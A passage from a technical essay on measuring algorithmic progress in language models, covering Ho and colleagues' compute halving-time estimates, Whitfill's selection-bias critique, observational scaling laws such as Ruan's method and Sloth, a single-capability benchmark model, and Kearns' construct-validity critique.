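Including dates reduced the error by almost a quarter, which is decent evidence that newer models do better than their size alone predicts. Ho and colleagues chose the first equation because its single rate is easier to interpret. It explains about 91% of the variance in held-out results. In the NeurIPS version, which used corrected data, the equation with separate rates had the lower error by a clearer margin, 0.042 against 0.048, but Ho and colleagues still treated the two as equally good. The gap weakly suggests that the rate depends on the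 text, even though all three collections test the same skill and two share a test set.

The compute-only equation in the last row of the table matters for benchmark regressions, which usually have only a compute figure for each model. Ho and colleagues attribute its failure to the fact that compute alone does not reveal whether a model had too little training data. A model with one parameter trained on 10²⁴ tokens would count as equal to one with 10¹² parameters trained on 10¹² tokens. In their data the ratio of parameters to tokens varies by more than five orders of magnitude. The fitting software may also have failed, because the equation did worse than predicting the same average loss for every model. An error of 0.0486 at 91% of variance explained implies a total variance of about 0.54, and the equation's error was larger than that. Whatever the reason, its halving times of one to five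 months are not credible.

### The halving time

With the chosen equation, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The widely quoted figure of eight months, or roughly 3× a year, comes from this estimate. A second calculation found that progress takes 8.6 months to reduce the loss by as much as a doubling of compute.

Comparing models with similar perplexity, as the threshold method does, gave a halving time of 14.9 months at Megatron-LM's perplexity level, 5.9 at GPT-2's and 6.9 at Gopher's. The perplexity ranges for the first two overlap (about 18 to 21 and 16 to 19), yet their halving times differ by a factor of 2.5. The NeurIPS version replaces these estimates with 11.7 months for Megatron-LM and 16.6 for a later model, ALiBi. Ho and colleagues do not rely on any of these estimates.

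They also used the regression to estimate the gain from the Transformer, by adding a factor that lowers both error terms for Transformer models. They found that this factor reduces the loss by 4.6%. Older architectures would need 7.2 times the compute to match that, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. The NeurIPS version puts the gain at 9.6 times. A change of a few per cent in loss converts into such a large gain because the fitted exponents are small.

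At this pace, progress from 2014 to 2023 compounds to a factor of about 22,000. Ho and colleagues are wary of that number because no comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000.

The result also depends on what counts as training data. Some older models were trained for hundreds of passes over a small dataset, so $D$ could mean either the size of the dataset or the number of tokens the model processed. The table gives the median halving time for each choice.

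| Definition of $D$ | First version (months) | NeurIPS version (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the dataset (the main choice) | 8.4 | 6.1 |
| All tokens processed, including repeats | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| The same, assuming one pass where the number is unknown | 9.1 | 1.7 |
| Repeats counted at a discount | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| The same, assuming one pass where the number is unknown | 9.2 | 5.8 |

A halving time of 1.7 months means efficiency improves more than 100× a year, and one of 9.2 months means 2.5× a year. The interval for the 1.7-month estimate includes negative values, so that fit does not rule out a decline in efficiency. Ho and colleagues argue against counting all repeated passes over the same text, because a model learns less from each new pass.

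### How the interval widened

The abstract of the first version, from March 2024, gives a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, and the abstract of the NeurIPS version, from later that year, gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. The published uncertainty grew by more than the difference in widths, because a 90% interval should be narrower than a 95% one.

Much of the change arises because the first abstract reported the interval from the single preferred equation, while the second reported an interval pooled over many equations. The first version already contained a pooled estimate, with a much wider interval than the one in its abstract. The table uses 95% intervals throughout and converts between halving times and yearly gains so that the estimates can be compared.

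| Estimate | Halving time (months) | 95% interval (months) | Yearly gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, preferred equation | 8.4 | 4.5 to 14.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| First version, pooled | 7.8 | 1.5 to 17.6 | 2.9 | 1.6 to 260 |
| NeurIPS version, preferred equation | 6.1 | 2.4 to 14.8 | 3.9 | 1.8 to 32 |
| NeurIPS version, pooled | 7.5 | 0.9 to 24.6 | 3.0 | 1.4 to 10,000 |
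| Restatement of 2026 | 7.6 | 2.0 to 20.5 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |

Ho and colleagues also rechecked the data and fixed errors, which shortened the preferred equation's halving time from 8.4 to 6.1 months. They had first pooled the ten best candidate equations, but several were the same equation with a different regularisation strength, so the pool understated how much the choice of equation matters. The NeurIPS version counts each equation structure once. Ho and colleagues say they are sceptical of the fastest rates and report them for transparency.

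The appendix to Ho's essay for Epoch AI restates the estimate as 3× a year, with an interval from 1.5× to 64×. According to a note there, Ho's team recalculated the interval with updated data, and the economist Parker Whitfill had found a bug in the code that did not change the numbers much.

The central estimate has changed little. The lower end of the interval has also stayed close to 1.5× a year, while the upper end has ranged from 6× to 10,000×. The upper end varies more because the rate is the date coefficient divided by the compute coefficient, and this ratio can be enormous when the data are consistent with a compute coefficient close to zero.

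### When compute and date rise together

A regression can separate compute from date only if some models depart from the general trend. Take three invented models:

| Released | Log compute | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24 | 30 |
| 2023 | 25 | 40 |
| 2024 | 26 | 50 |

Compute rises by one decade a year and performance by 10 points. Any pair of coefficients with $b + c = 10$ fits these numbers perfectly:

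| Points per decade of compute ($b$) | Points per year ($c$) | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 (no progress) |
| 8 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 10,000 |

If we add a fourth model from 2024, with a log compute of only 24 and a performance of 38, we can compare it with the large model from the same year. They differ by 12 points over two orders of magnitude of compute, so $b$ is 6, $c$ is 4 and the yearly gain is a factor of 4.6. This estimate depends heavily on the small model's measured performance. If that were 35, the gain would be 2.2, and if it were 41, the gain would be 17.

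Real datasets are less extreme than this, because every year has both large and small models. Ho and colleagues still list the problem among their main limitations, because developers introduced better algorithms and larger training runs at the same time, which makes their contributions hard to separate. More models reduce the random error, but not the bias that arises if the small models differ from the large ones in something besides compute. A university group may have trained the fourth model with worse methods than the company behind the third. With the company's methods, that model might have reached 41, and the right answer would then be 17, not 4.6.

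### Whitfill's selection-bias argument

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, formalized this worry. In the augmented scaling law, software quality depends only on the date, which would rule out, for example, Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI in 2025. Such differences would only add noise if they were unrelated to compute, but developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their methods are, for instance in small experiments.

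For simplicity, Whitfill drops the irreducible loss and the parameter term and keeps only data. Let $\varepsilon$ be the logarithm of how far a developer's software is ahead of the average for its year. The true relation is then

$$\ln L = \ln B - \beta \ln D - \beta_{\text{year}}(Y-Y_0) - \beta\varepsilon.$$

The regression leaves out $\varepsilon$, because nobody can observe it. Suppose that the average dataset grows at a rate $\delta$, so that $\ln D$ rises by $\delta$ a year, and that developers with more data than their contemporaries have better or worse software on average:

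$$\varepsilon = k\,\big(\ln D - \delta (Y-Y_0) - \text{constant}\big) + \text{noise}.$$

A developer with ten times as much data as its contemporaries then has software $10^k$ times as efficient. Substituting this into the true relation and collecting terms shows what the regression will find:

$$\hat\beta = \beta(1+k), \qquad \hat\beta_{\text{year}} = \beta_{\text{year}} - \beta k\delta.$$

The true rate of progress is $g = \beta_{\text{year}}/\beta$. The estimated rate is

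$$\hat g = \frac{g - k\delta}{1+k}.$$

The estimate is too low if $k$ is positive, because the regression attributes some of the effect of good software to data, and too high if $k$ is between −1 and 0. For example, if methods actually improve 3× a year and datasets grow 10× a year, the regression would estimate 1.7× a year with $k = 0.2$ and 7× with $k = -0.2$. Even a mild relationship distorts the estimate a lot, since a $k$ of 0.2 means only that a developer with ten times the data has software about 1.6 times as efficient.

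Whitfill gives an argument for each sign of $k$. The companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, which would make $k$ positive. But a company with much better algorithms may release the leading model with a modest amount of data and then have little reason to use more, which would make $k$ negative.

He also ran a simulation with the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' data and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The regression estimated 16.5% a year when software quality and data had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. He warns against taking the exact numbers seriously, because they depend on his assumption about how much software quality varies between developers.

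#### Could the rate be nine times too high?

Whitfill does not offer a corrected range, but he does cite evidence of the bias's size. Experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the algorithms fixed are not subject to this selection, and they give a $\beta$ of about 0.37, compared with 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' regression. If 0.37 is right, dividing the date coefficient by it gives a rate about one-ninth of theirs.

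This would cut the growth rate, which is the exponent, ninefold. A gain of 3× a year would become about 1.13×, and the halving time would rise from under eight months to almost six years. Whitfill calls the calculation a first pass and notes that the two values of $\beta$ could differ for many other reasons. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho accepts that growth might be as much as nine times slower and calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

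The ninefold figure looks too large, however, even on Whitfill's own formulas. If selection alone reduced $\beta$ from 0.37 to 0.04, then $k$ is about −0.89 and the date coefficient is also biased. The corrected $\beta_{\text{year}}$ is $0.036 - 0.33\delta$, which is negative if datasets grew by more than about 12% a year. Leading developers' datasets grew far faster than that, from 300 billion tokens for GPT-3 in 2020 to 15.6 trillion for Llama 3.1 in 2024. Selection could therefore explain the whole gap between 0.04 and 0.37 only if software quality had declined, which is hard to believe. Whitfill's formulas are for a simplified equation, but the result suggests that something else explains much of the gap.

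The low compute exponent may come from leaving out the irreducible loss, $E$, which the experiments include but Ho and colleagues' main equation does not. If 2 points of a loss of 3 were irreducible, an exponent of 0.37 on the remaining point would look like an exponent of about 0.12 on the whole loss. But leaving out $E$ shrinks the date coefficient in roughly the same proportion as the compute exponent, so their ratio, which is the rate of progress, hardly changes. Ho and colleagues also fit a version with an irreducible loss and got a halving time of 8.8 months, but the fit estimated $E$ as zero, so it was a weak test. They prefer to explain the low exponent by the range of compute, since most of their models used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, where scaling laws with quite different exponents have similar slopes.

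Ho still thinks that the compute needed for a given capability falls several times a year, partly because several methods all give fast rates. But these methods could all be wrong in the same direction, because Whitfill's objection applies to almost any estimate that relies on models developers chose to train. He suggests running experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or using an outside event that changed developers' compute without affecting the quality of their software. Whitfill's own estimate with two co-authors, which Ho's essay lists, is also 3× a year, with an interval from 2× to 40×.

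### From text prediction to other benchmarks

Perplexity is practical for this kind of regression because it has no guessing floor, researchers reported it for more than a decade, and it gives informative results for small models. Ho's essay says rates of progress are so uncertain partly because most benchmarks saturate too soon to show a long trend.

A halving time for text prediction measures progress on only one skill. The regression covers only pre-training, so it misses step-by-step reasoning, tools and better fine-tuning, the techniques that produced the very uneven gains in Davidson and colleagues' survey. A better architecture probably helps a model both answer science questions and predict Wikipedia text, but better data may not help with both. For example, adding code to the training set may greatly improve a model's score on a coding benchmark without improving its score on WikiText.

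In one reimplementation of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters, switching to a training set of the same size that included Wikipedia and other high-quality text reduced perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress reduces perplexity by about 10%, so this change in the data was worth nearly four years of progress on that test. It would presumably be worth much less on a test of programming.

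Text-prediction scores can also improve because of how researchers run the test. Splitting text into parts of words instead of whole words lowered perplexity by about 30% in one older model. Longer context, which gives the model more preceding text to use, may account for a loss reduction 10 to 60% as large as the one attributed to algorithms. Some models had also trained on the test text. Ho and colleagues found that about 85% of the models had trained on only the training part of a text collection, around 2% on neither the training nor the test part, and the rest on both. Refitting the equation to the 85% gave a halving time of 5.7 months, close to the main result.

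Even a correct rate for loss does not convert directly into a rate for a benchmark score. Lourie and colleagues found that scores on many tasks don't improve smoothly with loss. Where scores do improve smoothly, the same regression could be run with the logit of the score in place of the loss, giving each benchmark its own $b$ and $c$. This is difficult for a benchmark such as GPQA Diamond because its data cover only a few years, in which leading developers increased compute and improved their methods together, and many of the best models on it have no published compute figure.

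## Models fitted to many model families and benchmarks at once

A regression on a single benchmark often has too few models. Combining benchmarks helps, because a model that does well on one test tends to do well on others. An analyst can summarise each model's results as one or a few ability scores, then relate these to training compute. Such a relation, fitted to models that developers have already published, is called an observational scaling law. A compute-equivalent gain can differ between benchmarks only if the law allows more than one ability per model.

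### Ruan's two equations

Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto introduced the method in 2024. They collected the scores of 77 base models on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval. Base models have had only their main training run. The models came from 21 families, and the largest had used nearly 50,000 times as much compute as the smallest.

They condensed the scores with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models, then the one that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component is roughly an average of all the benchmarks and accounts for nearly 80% of the variance. The second emphasises mathematics and code, and the third mostly reflects programming. Together the three account for about 97%. A model's values on them form its capability vector, $S$.

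Two equations connect compute to a benchmark score. With $x$ for log compute, $s_b$ for the score on benchmark $b$ and $f$ for the model's family, they are

$$\operatorname{logit}(s_b) = \beta_b \cdot S + \alpha_b, \qquad S = \theta_f\, x + \nu_f.$$

The dot means multiplying each capability by its weight and adding the results. The weights $\beta_b$ describe which capabilities the benchmark draws on, and $\alpha_b$ describes how easy the benchmark is. $\theta_f$ is the rise in each capability per tenfold increase in compute, and $\nu_f$ is the family's starting level. The family appears only in the second equation, so two models with the same capabilities should get the same score on every benchmark, regardless of who trained them or how much compute was used.

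Substituting the second equation into the first gives the familiar sigmoid in log compute for each family and benchmark, with steepness $\beta_b \cdot \theta_f$. But the benchmarks now share information. A family with only three models has three scores on GSM8K, but its scores on the other seven benchmarks also help to estimate its capabilities.

### One family's compute in another family's units

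Ruan and the two co-authors wanted a more readable unit than $\beta_b \cdot S + \alpha_b$, so they converted it to the compute of a reference family, Llama 2. The conversion has three steps:

1. Fit $\beta_b$ and $\alpha_b$ to all models, and calculate $P = \beta_b \cdot S + \alpha_b$ for each one.
2. Using only the Llama 2 models, fit a straight line $P = w x + v$.
3. For any other model, find the log compute at which that line reaches the model's own $P$:

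$$x_{\text{eq}} = \frac{P - v}{w}.$$

The result is the model's Llama-2-equivalent compute, which is the compute a Llama 2 model would have needed to match it on that benchmark. This is the horizontal shift again, calculated from a smoothed score instead of the measured one. Dividing the equivalent compute by the compute the model used gives the model's compute-equivalent gain over Llama 2.

Ruan et al. used the unit mainly to label the horizontal axes of their plots. It can be calculated even for GPT-4, because $P$ depends only on benchmark results. Calculating a gain also requires the model's own compute, so models with unpublished compute still have to be excluded.

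The estimate of the slope $w$ also remains weak, because it comes from three sizes of Llama 2, and the largest used only ten times as much compute as the smallest. Pooling 77 models makes the benchmark weights more reliable, but the conversion into compute still requires dividing by $w$.

Adding a benchmark takes fairly little testing. The researchers used a criterion from the theory of experimental design to pick 12 of the 47 models in their fitting set, and the curves for GSM8K were almost the same as with all 47. They recommend testing 10 to 20 well-chosen models on a new benchmark.

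### Why one capability means one gain

Take an old family $r$ and a new family $f$. A new model at log compute $x$ has capability $\theta_f x + \nu_f$. The old family matches it on benchmark $b$ at the log compute $x'$ for which

$$\beta_b \cdot (\theta_r x' + \nu_r) = \beta_b \cdot (\theta_f x + \nu_f).$$

The term $\alpha_b$ has already cancelled, because it was on both sides. If there is only one capability, $\beta_b$ is a single number, and it cancels too:

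$$\log_{10} m = x' - x = \frac{(\theta_f - \theta_r)\,x + \nu_f - \nu_r}{\theta_r}.$$

Nothing on the right-hand side depends on the benchmark, so a one-capability model gives the same gain for every benchmark it is fitted to. The gain may change with compute if the two families have different slopes, but at any given compute it is the same for algebra and law.

With two or more capabilities, $\beta_b$ no longer cancels. Suppose for simplicity that both families have the same slopes $\theta$. Then

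$$\log_{10} m_b = \frac{\beta_b \cdot (\nu_f - \nu_r)}{\beta_b \cdot \theta} = \sum_k w_{bk}\,\delta_k, \qquad \delta_k = \frac{\nu_{fk} - \nu_{rk}}{\theta_k}, \qquad w_{bk} = \frac{\beta_{bk}\theta_k}{\sum_j \beta_{bj}\theta_j}.$$

Here $\delta_k$ is the new family's advantage on skill $k$, in orders of magnitude of compute. The weights $w_{bk}$ sum to 1 for each benchmark $b$, so the logarithm of the gain on a benchmark is a weighted average of the advantages on each skill.

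As an invented example, let a new family be ahead by 1 decade on the first skill and 0.2 on the second:

| Weights on the two skills | Shift (decades) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.0 | 10 |
| (½, ½) | 0.6 | 4.0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.2 | 1.6 |

With positive weights, the gain on any benchmark lies between 1.6 and 10. Negative weights allow gains outside that range. For example, a benchmark weighted (1.5, −0.5) would have a shift of 1.4 decades, a gain of 25. Principal components often have negative weights, which makes extreme gains possible and the components harder to interpret. Ruan et al. tried a variant that allows only positive weights, mainly to make the components easier to interpret.

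Gains can also differ if the analyst includes a term $\varepsilon_{fb}$ for family $f$'s special strength on benchmark $b$, which adds $\varepsilon_{fb}/(\beta_b \cdot \theta)$ to the shift. But a free term for every pair of family and benchmark can reproduce any pattern of gains, which amounts to estimating each gain separately.

#### Two models that need more than one capability

The scores published by Ruan et al. include clear cases of models whose gains differ between benchmarks. Meta made CodeLlama-7B by training Llama-2-7B on about 0.5 trillion more tokens, chosen to improve its programming, which raised its training compute by 26%. Phi-2 is a small Microsoft model trained partly on text generated by other models. The gains in the table come from a sigmoid through the scores of Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-70B, with a floor of 25% for the two multiple-choice tests and zero for HumanEval.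 In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most sensible ending to a short passage.

| Benchmark | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B | CodeLlama-7B | Gain | Phi-2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.8% | 69.8% | 31.1% | 0.10 | 57.9% | 14 |
| HellaSwag | 77.7% | 87.3% | 60.8% | 0.04 | 74.9% | 2.1 |
| HumanEval | 12.8% | 29.9% | 33.5% | 11 | 49.4% | 220 |

Most of these gains require extending the curve beyond the two Llama 2 models, so the exact figures are rough, but the order of the scores shows that the gains differ. CodeLlama and Phi-2 both beat Llama-2-70B on HumanEval and lose to Llama-2-7B on HellaSwag. Those two Llama models are ten times apart in compute, so if scores rise with compute, each model's gain on HumanEval is more than ten times its gain on HellaSwag. CodeLlama's lead over Llama-2-70B is under four points and could be partly chance, but Phi-2's is almost 20.

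A one-capability model would have to average these gains, so its rating of CodeLlama relative to Llama 2 would be too low for programming and too high for general knowledge. Phi-2's compute figure leaves out the compute used to generate its synthetic text, which inflates its gains. Correcting the figure would lower all three gains by the same factor, so the ratios between them would not change.

### How well the capabilities predict scores

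Ruan and co-authors tested the first equation by fitting it to weak models and predicting the scores of strong ones. They fitted it to the 47 models with no more compute than Llama-2-7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOP) and tested it on the other 30. They chose four tasks that earlier researchers had called "emergent" because scores seemed to jump at a certain scale: two arithmetic tasks, unscrambling words, and answering questions in Persian. The arithmetic tasks were too easy with the usual cut-off, so the researchers lowered it to a quarter of its value. Predictions from capabilities had much smaller errors than predictions from training compute or model size, and the apparent jumps became steep but smooth sigmoids.

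They also predicted how well chat models perform as agents, which take many actions in a row to complete a task. On two agent benchmarks, they held out the top 10% of models, including GPT-4, and predicted their results accurately from models that scored more than 10% lower. Programming ability had a large weight for both benchmarks.

The researchers published their fitted equations in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1-405B. The predictions were reasonably accurate and again beat those from compute, although the forecast for GSM8K without step-by-step reasoning was somewhat off. The predictions were less accurate for a task of converting text to phonetic symbols, perhaps because none of the eight benchmarks tests a similar skill. When the researchers averaged the BIG-Bench Hard tasks into one score, compute alone also gave reasonable predictions.

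This is good evidence for the first equation, but a gain also depends on the second, which relates compute to capability. The predictions start from a model's scores on other benchmarks, so they show that scores on different tests move together, but they do not test the second equation. The evidence for that equation is that the first component rises linearly with log compute within each family, with more than 90% of the variance explained. The fit is usually looser for the second and third components, which allow gains to differ between benchmarks.

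#### Techniques that change the weights

A post-training technique fits into this framework differently from a better training recipe. Step-by-step reasoning leaves the model and its capabilities $S$ as they were and changes how they translate into a score. Ruan and the co-authors therefore fitted GSM8K twice, with weights $\beta_0$ and $\alpha_0$ for plain prompting and $\beta_1$ and $\alpha_1$ for step-by-step prompting. If $w_0$ is the slope of the reference family under plain prompting, the gain is

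$$\log_{10} m = \frac{(\beta_1 - \beta_0)\cdot S + \alpha_1 - \alpha_0}{w_0}.$$

Unless the two sets of weights are equal, the gain changes with the model's capabilities. The fitted weights on MMLU and HumanEval were much higher with step-by-step reasoning, and its advantage grew markedly with scale. Sampling five solutions and taking the most common answer added a smaller improvement that grew less with scale. Phi models started to benefit from step-by-step reasoning at a smaller scale than other families, but improved more slowly after that. A single figure for the gain from a prompting technique therefore applies only to one model on one benchmark.

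### Sloth

In Ruan's second equation, each family has its own slope and starting level on every capability. With three capabilities, that is six numbers per family, which is more than many families have models. In *Sloth*, short for "skills scaling laws" and released in December 2024, Maia Polo and colleagues let only the starting level $\nu_{fk}$ differ between families. For a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens, skill $k$ is

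$$S_k = \nu_{fk} + p_k \ln N + q_k \ln D + r_k \ln N \ln D.$$

A benchmark score is modeled as a sigmoid function of a weighted sum of the skills, with a floor at the guessing rate. The most accurate version replaces the sigmoid with a small neural network constrained to be increasing.

Sharing the slopes and skills reduces the number of parameters. With 30 families, 12 benchmarks and three skills, Sloth has 159 parameters, while a separate sigmoid for each benchmark with its own term for every family has 396. The reduction comes from assuming that a family's 12 gains follow from its three skill levels, so its gains on GSM8K and on harder mathematics problems can't vary independently.

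#### Predicting larger models

In the main test, Maia Polo and colleagues held out all but the smallest model of one family at a time and predicted the scores of the held-out models. The data covered 12 benchmarks from two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard, including GPQA, MATH Level 5 and MMLU. Sloth's average error was about the same as, or lower than, that of a similar equation treating each benchmark separately. Sloth also often beat equations that used only total compute. The pattern was the same when they kept the family's two smallest models instead of one.

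Requiring a family's gains to follow from a few skills did not make predictions worse, at least for ordinary model families on these 12 tests. For some benchmarks, a version with no family terms did about as well. This suggests that families differ little on those benchmarks once size and training data are accounted for, so gains between them should be small.

The researchers also tested Sloth beyond the leaderboard. It predicted Llama-3-70B's programming score on HumanEval fairly accurately when that model was left out of the fit. It also predicted how often the largest models of three families would solve a mathematics problem in at least one of several attempts. On an agent benchmark, the researchers had to drop the family terms to avoid overfitting. They warn that the neural-network version may extrapolate badly to models unlike those in the data.

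Sloth treats the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model as separate families, so it can measure how tuning affects each skill. Instruction tuning greatly improved the skill behind IFEval, which tests whether answers follow checkable instructions, such as using a given word a certain number of times. It had mixed effects on knowledge and tended to lower reasoning slightly. This corresponds to a large compute-equivalent gain on IFEval and a gain around or below 1 on many reasoning tests, the same pattern Davidson and colleagues found for InstructGPT.

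The names of the skills are less reliable than the gains. Maia Polo and colleagues prove that their data determine the skills only up to a transformation that mixes them, because an analyst can mix the skills, adjust the benchmark weights to compensate, and get the same predicted scores. The gain on GSM8K is unaffected because it depends only on predicted scores, but a "gain in reasoning" depends on which mixture the analyst chose. The interpretation of the skills also changed with their number. With two skills, instruction following merged with the others, and with four it behaved differently.

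#### How the extra compute would be spent

Sloth also exposes an ambiguity in the idea of equivalent compute. Suppose a new family is better by $\Delta\nu$ and we ask how many more tokens the old family would need to catch up on benchmark $b$, with the number of parameters fixed. The answer is

$$\ln m_b = \frac{\beta_b \cdot \Delta\nu}{\beta_b \cdot (q + r \ln N)}.$$

If the old family used more parameters instead, the denominator would be $\beta_b \cdot (p + r \ln D)$. The two answers are equal only if parameters and tokens are equally useful for that benchmark. In the fitted model, reasoning depends mainly on the number of parameters and only slightly on tokens. A lead in reasoning therefore converts to far more compute when expressed as extra tokens than when expressed as extra parameters.

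Davidson and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the old method uses its compute optimally. But in Sloth, the optimal split between parameters and training tokens depends on the skill. With 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, it is 31 billion parameters and 0.18 trillion tokens for reasoning, and 0.7 billion parameters and 7.8 trillion tokens for following instructions.

I would not train a model on the recommendation for reasoning, because it uses the smallest dataset that the researchers allowed and so lies at the edge of the fit's data. It also nearly matches Meta's OPT-30B, which belongs to a family of weak models. OPT-66B, trained on the same small dataset, scores 27% on MMLU, close to guessing. The family terms may attribute OPT's weakness to its recipe when part of the cause was too little text, which would exaggerate the gains of later families over OPT.

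### One capability score for 38 benchmarks

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues went the other way and gave each model a single capability. The estimated score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$s_{b,m} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (S_m - D_b)\big),$$

where $S_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. They fitted the equation to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

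Compute plays no part in this fit. Ho and colleagues brought it in afterwards with a second equation,

$$S_m = k \ln C_m + a_m,$$

where $C_m$ is training compute, $k$ is the capability gained for each unit of $\ln C$, and $a_m$ is the quality of the model's algorithms and data. They estimated $k$ within single families, where the recipe stays fixed, and averaged three of them. With the average $k$ of 0.168, they calculated $a_m$ for every model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The yearly gain is

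$$r = e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6.$$

Compute and algorithms together raised the frontier by about 0.55 units a year. Compute would have to grow roughly 4.5-fold a year to account for 0.25 of that, so by these estimates better methods and more compute contributed about equally.

The central figure of 6× is twice the 3× from the earlier regression on text prediction, but the choice of family changes it a lot:

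| Family used to estimate $k$ | $k$ | Yearly rise in $a$ | Yearly gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 | 7 to 50 |

A small difference in $k$ has a large effect because $k$ enters the calculation twice. If compute improves performance less, a larger part of the observed improvement is attributed to better methods, and each unit of improvement is also equivalent to more compute. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it.

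Other choices moved the estimate just as much. Estimating $k$ from all models together, ignoring family, gives 0.22 and a yearly gain of 2.7×. Ho and colleagues consider that slope too steep, as pooled slopes tend to be. Adding the release date to the regression gives a yearly gain of about 20×, which implies a $k$ of about 0.12, the same as for Llama 3.1. A third variant measures progress among the models with the best methods for their time, which are not necessarily the most capable models, and gives 9×.

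#### The assumption of equal gains

In this system, two models score the same on a benchmark only if they have the same $S$. The slope $\alpha_b$ and difficulty $D_b$ cancel, so an old recipe needs the same extra compute to catch up on every test. The 6× a year applies equally to competition mathematics, coding and identifying where a photograph was taken. This is not evidence that progress was even across benchmarks, because the equation assumes it.

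The figure is an average over the benchmarks included in the fit. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence without adding any questions. Their collection also probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Dropping random benchmarks changed the speed of the whole frontier only modestly. It was 0.55 units a year with the full collection and between 0.43 and 0.64 in 95% of the trials.

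#### What the leftover errors suggest

The gaps between predicted and actual scores show where a single measure of capability is not enough. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the equation explains 81% of the variance on average, but Ho and colleagues identify two benchmarks that it fits less well. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores higher than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scores lower. On GeoBench, the photograph test, Gemini models score higher than predicted and several Claude models score lower. Ho and colleagues read this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for images.

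These errors can be converted into compute. If a model's actual score differs from its prediction by $\rho$ on the logit scale, its gain on that benchmark differs from its overall gain by

$$\Delta \log_{10} m_b = \frac{\rho}{2.30\, k\, \alpha_b}.$$

If a model scores 60% on a hypothetical benchmark with a slope of 2, and its predicted score was 50%, then $\rho$ is 0.41. With $k$ at 0.168, the model's gain on that benchmark is 3.3 times the overall figure. If the same model scored 40% on another benchmark with the same slope and predicted score, its gain there would be the overall figure divided by 3.3, so the two gains would differ by a factor of 11. Ordinary-looking errors of ten points can therefore hide large differences in compute.

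Some of the errors don't reflect real differences in skill, because many scores come from outside sources that tested models with different prompts or tools, and the equation has no minimum score to account for guessing. Still, the Claude and Gemini errors follow a pattern. Ho and colleagues cite Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, which found that two components explain most of the variance. One resembles Ho and colleagues' capability score. Burnham called the other "Claudiness" because models that score high on it are strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics, as Claude models often are. Gains can vary between benchmarks only if there are at least two components.

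Ho and colleagues also checked whether developers do better on the benchmarks they advertise. They compared nine recent benchmarks on which at least one large developer had reported results with ten on which none had. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the advertised benchmarks, which is equivalent to doubling training compute at a $k$ of 0.168. But random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps of similar size, so the difference may be due to chance.

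### Do the fitted capabilities measure ability?

All of these models treat a few fitted numbers as abilities. This is justified if the numbers have what social scientists call construct validity, meaning that they track what they are supposed to measure. Kearns applied this idea to language models in an Oxford master's thesis that became public in February 2026.

If MATH and the harder FrontierMath both measure mathematical ability, models that do well on one should do well on the other, and scores on the two should agree more closely with each other than with scores on, say, a history quiz. If scores on all tests agree equally closely, they are evidence of a general ability to do well on tests, but not of a separate mathematical ability.

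This is difficult with language models because larger models score higher on almost every benchmark. Kearns argues that the first principal component in Ruan's method is largely a proxy for model size. Earlier studies that applied psychologists' methods to language models found something similar. In one study of 29 models, the most important factor had a 0.70 correlation with the logarithm of the number of parameters. In another, of 591 models, a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, and size explained 25% of the variation in that factor.

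These figures suggest that size matters a great deal but doesn't explain everything. If a capability depended only on compute, all families would lie on the same line and every gain would be 1. Phi lies far off the common trend in Ruan's data, which shows that the first component captures more than compute. But the analysis picks the components that explain the most variation, and in a dataset where compute varies 50,000-fold, most variation comes from scale. Differences between recipes at the same compute, which are what a gain measures, have less influence on which components it picks.

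Kearns also objects that principal component analysis has no term for measurement error, so it treats a lucky score or a mislabelled question as part of a model's ability. Since the same capabilities are used in the equation for every benchmark, a lucky score on one shifts the model's estimated gains on all the others. Kearns concludes that capabilities extracted this way are hard to interpret and that they overfit the benchmarks used to estimate them.

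The thesis proposes a "structured capabilities" model as a remedy. In it, a language model's size influences its capabilities, as in a scaling law, and the capabilities influence its scores with some random error, as in psychological testing. Kearns fitted the structured model to Open LLM Leaderboard results. It fitted better than the psychologists' approach after accounting for complexity, and it no longer had a dominant factor that looked like size. Its capabilities also gave more accurate predictions than Ruan's approach for benchmarks outside the fit.

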